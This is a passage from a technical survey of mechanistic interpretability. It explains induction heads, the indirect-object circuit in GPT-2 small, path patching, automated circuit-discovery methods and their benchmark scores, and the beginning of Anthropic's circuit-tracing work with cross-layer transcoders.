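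Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning induction first helps models develop the more abstract ability. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by discouraging copying during training. They left a token out of the training objective whenever an induction head could have predicted it, which excluded 31.7% of the text. The resulting billion-parameter model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, it scored 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, it outscored the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had seen in training didn't occur.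 However, the model still had some weak induction heads, and the main comparison used one training run per condition, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a little induction helps.

For tasks that depend on repetition, the original finding has held up better. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a built-in copying component formed 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size formed 13 to 15. One would expect this difference if induction heads normally do the copying.

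A single head may matter much less than the whole group. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three of eight small models but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer beside it did at least as much damage. Training also affects how much models rely on these heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that duplicate layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Ablating induction heads hurt these models' few-shot performance more than an ordinary model's, although function-vector heads remained important.

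### From John to Mary in GPT-2 small

Induction heads complete a pattern by copying, but Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a behavior closer to a decision. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule that gives the answer is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was higher than the other name's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

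GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers write "head 9.6" for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. In the example, the information travels as follows.

At "went", previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads at the second "John" also attend to the token after the earlier occurrence, which is "went", as in the Priya example. Here, later heads use the induction heads' output as a further signal that "John" is a repeated name and as a pointer to where it first appeared, rather than to predict "went" again.

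At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy information from it. The name-mover heads would otherwise attend to both names, but the S-inhibition heads' output changes their queries so that they mostly avoid "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

All three types of composition occur in this chain. The previous-token heads alter the induction heads' keys, the induction and duplicate-token heads alter the values that the S-inhibition heads copy, and the S-inhibition heads alter the name movers' queries.

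| Class | Heads | Where they act and what they attend to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Signal the same thing by another route |
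| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From "to" to one or both names | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

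### Path patching, step by step

Ordinary activation patching would show that S-inhibition head 8.6 matters, but not which later components it works through. To isolate one connection at a time, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It needs a second prompt with the same structure and no right answer, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". To test whether head 8.6 directly affects where the name movers attend, the procedure is:

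1. Run the network on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Start another run on the Mary and John prompt. Hold the output of every attention head at its saved value, except for head 8.6, which gets its value from the three-name prompt.
3. Let the MLP layers recompute as usual. The change in head 8.6 can now spread through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through other attention heads.
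4. Record the queries that the name movers would compute under these conditions.
5. Run the Mary and John prompt one last time, replacing only those queries, and measure how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls.

A large drop means the direct connection matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts and repeated the test for every head.

They traced the circuit backward from the output. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits identified the three name movers and two heads with the opposite effect. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then identified the S-inhibition heads. The paths into the S-inhibition heads' values led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the paths into the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads.

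At each stage they also checked whether the heads did what their names suggest. If a name mover copies names, its output-value matrix should raise the logit of any name it is given. For all three name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Swapping the intermediate result

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with output from prompts in which one or both signals had changed. Changing all the names but keeping their order leaves only the position signal intact. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal and leaves the name signal unchanged. The table gives the resulting lead of "Mary" over "John".

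| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These results come close to a simple sum:

lead ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if it is reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The circuit's main intermediate result is therefore a location. It corresponds to Texas in the Dallas question, and swapping it changes the answer: with both signals reversed, the network favours "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

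The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the signal in their output lowered the lead at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had an effect less than 8% as large.

### Backup heads and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, they expected the lead to collapse, but it fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers, though the cutoff was arbitrary. Four of these behave much like the regular name movers, while two attend equally to both names and copy both. The researchers guessed, but didn't test, that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

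The two negative name movers attend to "Mary" and make it *less* likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the prediction because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) credits McDougall and colleagues with later explaining negative heads more specifically as copy suppression, a general mechanism for holding back tokens that already appear in the text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists head 10.7 as the copy suppression head they identified. Wang and colleagues also found that the negative heads work against copying on random repeated tokens, which fits this explanation and suggests that the heads have a function beyond this task.

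### How well the circuit scored

The whole network's average lead was 3.56. Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the lead by 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%. A cruder circuit, which left out the negative heads, the backups and some of the duplicate-token and induction heads, had a gap of only 0.1. However, this circuit was incomplete, because ablating random sets of heads, or whole classes, from both the circuit and the full network made the circuit fail while the full network kept working.

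The full circuit passed those two tests of completeness but failed a harder one. Wang and colleagues added heads to the ablated set one at a time, choosing those that most increased the difference between the circuit and the network. With the worst set ablated, the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. Such sets mixed heads from several classes, for example two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

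In the minimality test, every head contributed at least 1% of the original lead under some condition, but the contributions varied widely. With all four induction heads removed from the circuit, the lead was 0.97, and restoring head 5.5 alone raised it to 2.12. The weakest backup heads each added about 0.04. The next section covers attempts to find this circuit automatically and disputes over these scores.

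An average lead also reflects little of the network's mistakes, because they are rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports 640 mistakes on 60,000 prompts and proposes testing whether a circuit gives the same wrong answers as the network. A circuit that answered all 640 prompts correctly would have a slightly higher average lead, but it would explain the network's behavior less well.

### What it left unexplained

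The circuit contains only attention heads, although the task also needs MLP layers. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the lead. Ablating any single later layer had little effect, but ablating all the later layers together lowered the lead to −1.1. The later layers evidently do something important together, but Wang and colleagues left identifying it to future work. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

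The circuit explains why the network prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. The ablation replaces activations with their average over similar three-name sentences, which preserves the information that a name should come next. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens, which the difference between the two names' logits does not measure.

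### Changing the names and their order

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 single-token English first names. Within those limits, the choice of names and the length of the opening made little difference. When they took the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences with longer openings, the lead rose only from 3.56 to 3.57.

Since the circuit works by detecting repetition, the researchers reasoned that repeating the correct name, "Mary", should confuse the network. They tested this by adding a sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers had used the circuit to predict a weakness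 correctly, though they acknowledged that people could have found it without the circuit.

A network that strictly discarded every repeated name would have no basis for an answer here, but GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" about three-quarters of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated why, using their own prompts with two or three mentions of the correct name. The table shows the average lead of the correct name.

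| Mentions of the correct name | Whole network | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | None needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit performed better than the full network. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The original circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", and the test ablates the paths from all other tokens. The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and it always suppresses "John". In the full network, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary".

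Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits with path patching and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections, and they only had to add 10 from each extra mention of "Mary". The enlarged circuits recovered somewhat under 80% of the network's lead. So the network uses the same parts on these prompts, but the three-step rule oversimplifies what they do. Several S-inhibition heads, such as 7.3 and 7.9, favour the repeated "John" even when both names are repeated, which may be why the network usually gets the answer right.

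*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break the position signal into readable features, and found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after the "and" that joins the two names. One likely reason is that the induction heads attend to whatever follows the first "John", which is "and" in "When John and Mary went" but "went" in "When Mary and John went". Wang and colleagues had pooled the two orders. They expected the signal to consist mostly of the distance between the two mentions of "John", but could not confirm it.

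Later researchers have therefore studied the two orders separately. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found subtly different circuits for them, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats them as separate datasets. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each individual prompt. On the prompts with a second "Mary", Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small did better when "Mary" came first. They tentatively attributed this to previous-token head 2.2, which mainly picks up whichever name appears first. Other networks may perform the task differently, since *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that several models with about a billion parameters rely on different types of head for it.

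## Automatic circuit search and how far its results can be trusted

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand, using the result of each patching experiment to choose the next. Searching by hand becomes impractical in larger networks. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections, or edges, between the components of GPT-2 small, and testing each edge takes a forward pass on every prompt. Each component can send information to every later one, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges. Each forward pass also takes longer in a larger network.

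In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a measure of the network's performance. Next, they decide whether the graph's nodes will be whole heads and MLP layers or smaller units such as neurons. Then they patch repeatedly to remove every edge that does not matter. Conmy and colleagues automated only this last step, with an algorithm called ACDC. People still have to choose the task and work out what the remaining components do.

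### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC starts with the whole network and works backward from the output. At each node it goes through the incoming edges and replaces what each one carries with what it would carry on an altered prompt. Let G be the whole network and H the part that remains at a given moment. ACDC removes the edge e permanently if

D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Edges that ACDC has removed stay patched while it tests the rest, so its decision about one edge depends on its earlier decisions.

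Conmy and colleagues tested whether their search algorithm, ACDC, could recover circuits that people had already traced by hand. One of these circuits makes GPT-2 small favour a number above 17 when completing sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". ACDC kept 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

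On the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers, which are heads that work against the correct answer. Removing them increases that answer's lead, so an algorithm designed to preserve the lead discards them. With KL divergence as the measure, ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds. Its results also depended on the replacement activations. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did badly with activations from altered prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

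### Estimating every edge from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an activation changes slightly. If M is the measure of performance, such as the lead, and e is the activation on an edge, patching that edge changes M by approximately

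(e_altered − e_clean) · ∂M/∂e

where the gradient comes from the clean run. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all the edges at once. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, ranks the edges by the absolute size of this estimate and keeps as many as the researcher wants.

The formula is a linear approximation, which is often inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as the true values. Even so, EAP recovered hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, because inaccurate scores can still select the right circuit if the important edges rank near the top. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which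 worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

EAP fails badly when the gradient is close to zero at the clean prompt even though patching the edge would have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with a variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients. It runs the network on a series of blends between the two prompts and averages the gradient over them:

(e_altered − e_clean) · (1/m) · Σ ∂M/∂e

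where the sum runs over m blends, from mostly altered to fully clean. They found that five blends were enough. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the measure. Its value and its gradient are both zero when nothing has been patched, so plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

### A worked example with three heads

Suppose that heads A, B and C each have one edge to the output. Their activations a, b and c are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the lead of the correct answer is

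lead = 4 · min(1, a + b) + 0.5 · c

which is 4.5 on the clean prompt. A and B are redundant, since either one supplies the full 4 points.

In this example, ACDC uses the lead as its measure and a threshold of 1. It tests A first. Patching A changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Patching B now lowers the lead by 4, so ACDC keeps B. Patching C lowers the lead by only 0.5, so ACDC removes C. The circuit is B alone, with a lead of 4. If ACDC had tested B first, the circuit would have been A alone. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing also affected one of their real results.

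EAP uses gradients at the clean prompt, where those for A and B are zero because a + b is 2 and the lead stops rising once the sum reaches 1. EAP therefore ranks C first, although C contributes least. EAP-IG raises all three activations together through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient for each of A and B is 4 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so it averages 1.6.

| Edge from | Effect of patching it alone | ACDC, testing A first | EAP score | EAP-IG score |
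|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Removed | 0 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 | Kept | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | Removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hanna and colleagues found this kind of failure on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this mistake. On the indirect-object task, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 0.8.

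Hanna and colleagues also warned against judging a circuit, as earlier work had done, by how many components it shares with one traced by hand. EAP's circuits scored well on this measure but were often unfaithful, since a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks one essential edge.

In the three-head example, even exact patching gives A and B a score of zero if they are tested separately. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured the same problem in GPT-2 small. When tested on their own, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the regular name movers only 0.14, because the backups take over when the regular heads fail. With later heads held at their original values so they could not compensate, the regular name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

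The search method JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets do the most damage. It begins with large sets, which reveal joint effects, and moves to smaller ones to separate the effects of their members. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching of single heads took 97 minutes. On smaller models it was slower than exact patching.

### A common benchmark

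Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*, to compare such methods on four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. They used four models with 117 million to eight billion parameters, and tested a model on a task only if it got at least 75% of the answers right. Some of the test prompts are private, so researchers submit their circuits to an online leaderboard for scoring.

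MIB scores a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. If m is the average lead, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A circuit with f = 1 has the same average lead as the network. Plotting f against size gives a curve, which MIB summarises in two ways. The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CMD penalises a circuit that favours the correct answer more strongly than the network does, while CPR rewards it.

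These are some of the original CMD results:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

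EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, although EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few prompts, because it is so slow, and that testing edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many at once.

They also trained a small model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had designed, so they knew which edges belonged to it. They scored each method on how well it ranked those edges above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. The best variant of EAP-IG scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random rankings, which averaged 0.44.

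### Higher scores since 2025

Three teams entered the circuit-finding track of a 2025 competition on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on EAP-IG by averaging the edge scores of several methods. The team's CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

A circuit that matched the network at every size would have a CPR of 1, so these circuits favor the correct name far more strongly than GPT-2 small does. They must also differ from the circuits in the table, because a CPR of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85. The same edge scores can produce both kinds of circuit. Hanna and colleagues note that choosing the edges with the highest positive scores gives a better-performing circuit, while choosing by absolute value also includes edges that work against the answer.

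*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then took first place on the leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method, MAttr, learns a score for every component by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size k, largely preserves the k highest-scoring components, patches the others and adjusts the scores to keep the output correct. Because k varies during training, one run produces a ranking for all circuit sizes.

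Arora and colleagues themselves describe two flaws in CPR. The lead has no upper limit, so a very high score at one circuit size can hide a failure at another. CPR also gives half its weight to circuits that contain more than half the network, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25 there.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, with whole components as nodes. They summed 1 − CMD over the twelve, so perfect circuits would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1. MAttr scored 1.0 because many of its circuits showed the behaviour much more strongly than the full network did. When they capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, MAttr scored higher than JuntaLearner. MAttr's small circuits recover the behaviour well, so its lead on the leaderboard is only partly an artefact of CPR.

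A low CMD is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a network computes an answer, while a high CPR is more useful to an engineer who wants to strengthen the behaviour.

### What replaces the rest of the network

Every faithfulness score depends on what the researcher substitutes for the activations outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in 2024 that such scores are not robust, and Mueller and colleagues cite them for the point that the altered prompt largely defines the task. For instance, if the altered prompt replaces one of the names with a random name, the circuit only has to prefer "Mary" to that name.

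The search results also depend on what replaces the model's original activations. In the MIB benchmark, edge attribution patching (EAP) was tested on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better, was 0.03 when the search used activations from altered prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the benchmark's final test also uses altered prompts.

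Replacing everything outside a circuit with zeros can break the network even when the ablated parts are unimportant, as Hanna and colleagues note, so a circuit that scores badly on this test may still be correct. MIB addresses this by fixing the altered version of every prompt in advance, so that all methods are tested the same way. This makes scores comparable, but a circuit that passes explains only the difference between those prompts and their altered versions. A better search algorithm can't remove this limit, because it comes from the researcher's choice of which prompts to compare.

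Researchers also have to decide how to average. Suppose the lead rises by 4 between the altered and the clean version of one prompt, and by 0.1 for another. A circuit produces rises of 3.8 and 0.3. Its faithfulness is 0.95 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, so its average distance from 1 is

(0.05 + 2) / 2 = 1.025

which looks terrible. Adding up the rises before dividing gives 4.1 / 4.1 = 1, which looks perfect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues for the second method, because very high errors on prompts where the network itself shows little effect come from dividing by a small number and do not indicate a serious defect in the circuit. The second method has a weakness of its own, visible in this example: errors in opposite directions cancel.

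Even with these choices fixed, a faithfulness score can rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each of several search algorithms 30 times per task, paired circuits of the same size from the same algorithm, and checked which circuit in each pair behaved better on prompts that the search had not used. In one set of comparisons, the worse circuit scored higher on the usual measure, based on KL divergence, in 15.9% of pairs from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG and 20.6% from ACDC. The algorithms had already found the better circuit in these pairs, so the errors came from the score.

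### Formal tests of published circuits

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and researchers often accept a circuit because its score seems high enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaced this judgement with statistical tests of three properties of an ideal circuit: it preserves the network's behaviour, the behaviour is located in it, and it contains nothing unnecessary. The paper applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that researchers had built into a model had the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

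The built-in circuits passed the tests, so the tests are not impossibly strict. A discovered circuit could fail for either of two reasons, and the tests don't show which. The search may have missed some parts or included irrelevant ones, in which case a better algorithm would help. Or the network may not perform the task in a small, separate part at all, in which case no algorithm could find a circuit that passes.

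*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the developers of DiscoGP, a method that removes individual weights as well as edges, found that well-known circuits had very low faithfulness when run in isolation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead patched the circuit itself and left the rest of the network alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that one version of EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted the intended task about as much as the best methods did on four of five tasks. On three of the five, however, it damaged the model's other tasks even more on average, so the heads were necessary for the intended task but not specific to it.

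Conmy and colleagues checked for the opposite error, in which an algorithm finds a circuit that isn't there. They reset the trained weights of networks, which left them unable to perform the task, and ran three search methods on them. All three matched the output of the trained networks much more closely than the output of the reset ones, as they should if they pick up something real. But two of the methods, which learn or rank components from gradients, still had some success on the reset networks when they replaced activations with zeros. The third method, ACDC, was less prone to this.

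### Two circuits for the same behaviour

The criticisms so far mostly assume that there is one correct circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2025, arguing that several incompatible circuits can explain the same behaviour. They call this a problem of identifiability, a statistical term for whether the evidence can single out one explanation.

A hypothetical network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when they differ. This is the XOR operation from the dog-head circuit. One route computes "x or y" and subtracts "x and y". A second route computes "x but not y" and "y but not x" and adds them. The network outputs 1 if the sum of the two routes' results is at least 1.

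| x | y | First route | Second route | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is still correct for all four inputs if we remove either route by setting its contribution to zero or to its average of 0.5. Each route is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit. The two circuits share no components and have different intermediate steps. An algorithm that checked every possible circuit would find both.

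Neither route alone passes the completeness test from the first section, so the complete circuit contains both. Hanna and colleagues argue more generally that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is also complete should be nearly unique. They could not show that their own circuits were complete, partly because it is unclear which ablations to choose.

Redundancy also means that "the circuit for a task" can refer either to the components that are enough to produce a behaviour or to those that must be removed to disable it. In the three-head example, head B alone is enough to produce most of the lead, but a researcher would have to remove both A and B to disable the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MAttr, which learns by patching everything outside the circuit, recovered behaviour about as well as JuntaLearner, which learns by patching the circuit.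 JuntaLearner was better at disabling behaviour in 12 of 15 combinations of model and task. Both meanings are valid, so researchers should specify which one they are using when they report a circuit.

A complete circuit can still have more than one interpretation. If two properties always occur together in the test prompts, researchers can't tell from those prompts which one a component represents. More varied prompts, like those Wang and colleagues used to separate names from positions, can rule out many interpretations, but there may always be others that nobody has thought of.

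### Different data and settings

The circuit a method returns also depends on the details of the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists several that matter, including the threshold, the performance measure, the direction of patching, the penalty for large circuits and the choice of prompts. It criticizes the way researchers usually present the result as a single fixed circuit.

One cause is sampling. According to Arad and colleagues, a team in the MIB competition noticed that EAP-IG gave some edges a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another from the same task. Such an edge appears to help with some prompts and hurt with others. The team recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. Together with two changes to how the team chose among the remaining edges, this gave the lowest CMD,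 or tied for it, on several tasks.

The same method did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. MIB has 10,000 training questions for indirect objects. It has only 110 for the multiple-choice task, which may be too few to tell a stable edge from an unstable one.

This kind of instability is mainly a weakness of the algorithms, and more data or repeated runs should reduce it. If the differences remain in large samples, they cast doubt on the idea of a single circuit, because the network may be using different parts for different prompts. A later section examines how much circuits vary across prompts and tasks.

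### Training networks with few connections

All these methods search for a small circuit in a densely connected network. Researchers at OpenAI instead tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

A circuit is easier to trace when each neuron has few inputs. Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons and each neuron takes input from all 1,000 in the layer before. Tracing one neuron back through three layers involves about two million connections, with 1,000 in the first step and a million in each of the next two. If each neuron has only five inputs, the same trace involves at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 connections, which a person could examine one by one. The researcher also has less need to decide which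 weak connections to ignore. The methods in this section differ mostly in how that decision is made.

The drawback is that the models are, in the researchers' words, "extremely expensive to train and deploy", and they doubt that anyone will use the method directly to train the most capable models. They hope instead to produce a moderately sized model that people can understand completely, and suggest that even one at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would greatly advance the theory of how such systems think. By November 2026, the survey by Barez and colleagues listed weight-sparse training as one of several ways to design networks for interpretability, alongside sparse features and sparse attention.

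Sparse training makes circuits easier to find and read, but it doesn't guarantee that a task has only one circuit. The two XOR routes above have so few connections that both would easily fit in a sparse network. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show that an ordinary model performs the same task in the same way, because restricting the weights may lead training to a different solution. The OpenAI researchers have begun to use sparse models to explain an existing dense model, and describe those results as preliminary.

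## The capital of the state containing Dallas: tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic left a finished model unchanged and trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of it, whereas OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse model from scratch. They published Anthropic's approach, known as circuit tracing, in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt in the second paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

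### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

A transcoder is a model that imitates an MLP layer. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is therefore more likely to have a single meaning that a person can recognise, so researchers call the units features.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features of that layer have the activations

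a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

where the encoder W_enc(ℓ) is a learned matrix with one direction for each feature. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

where the sum runs over the layers k from 1 to ℓ, and the decoder W_dec(k→ℓ) determines what the features of layer k add at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

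The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it misses a substantial part of what the MLP layers do.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that the model amplifies over several layers appears as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. In one comparison, cross-layer transcoders shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, with separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, so it would be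 misleading if the interaction also occurs in the original model.

### Building the graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which by itself is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token half the time.

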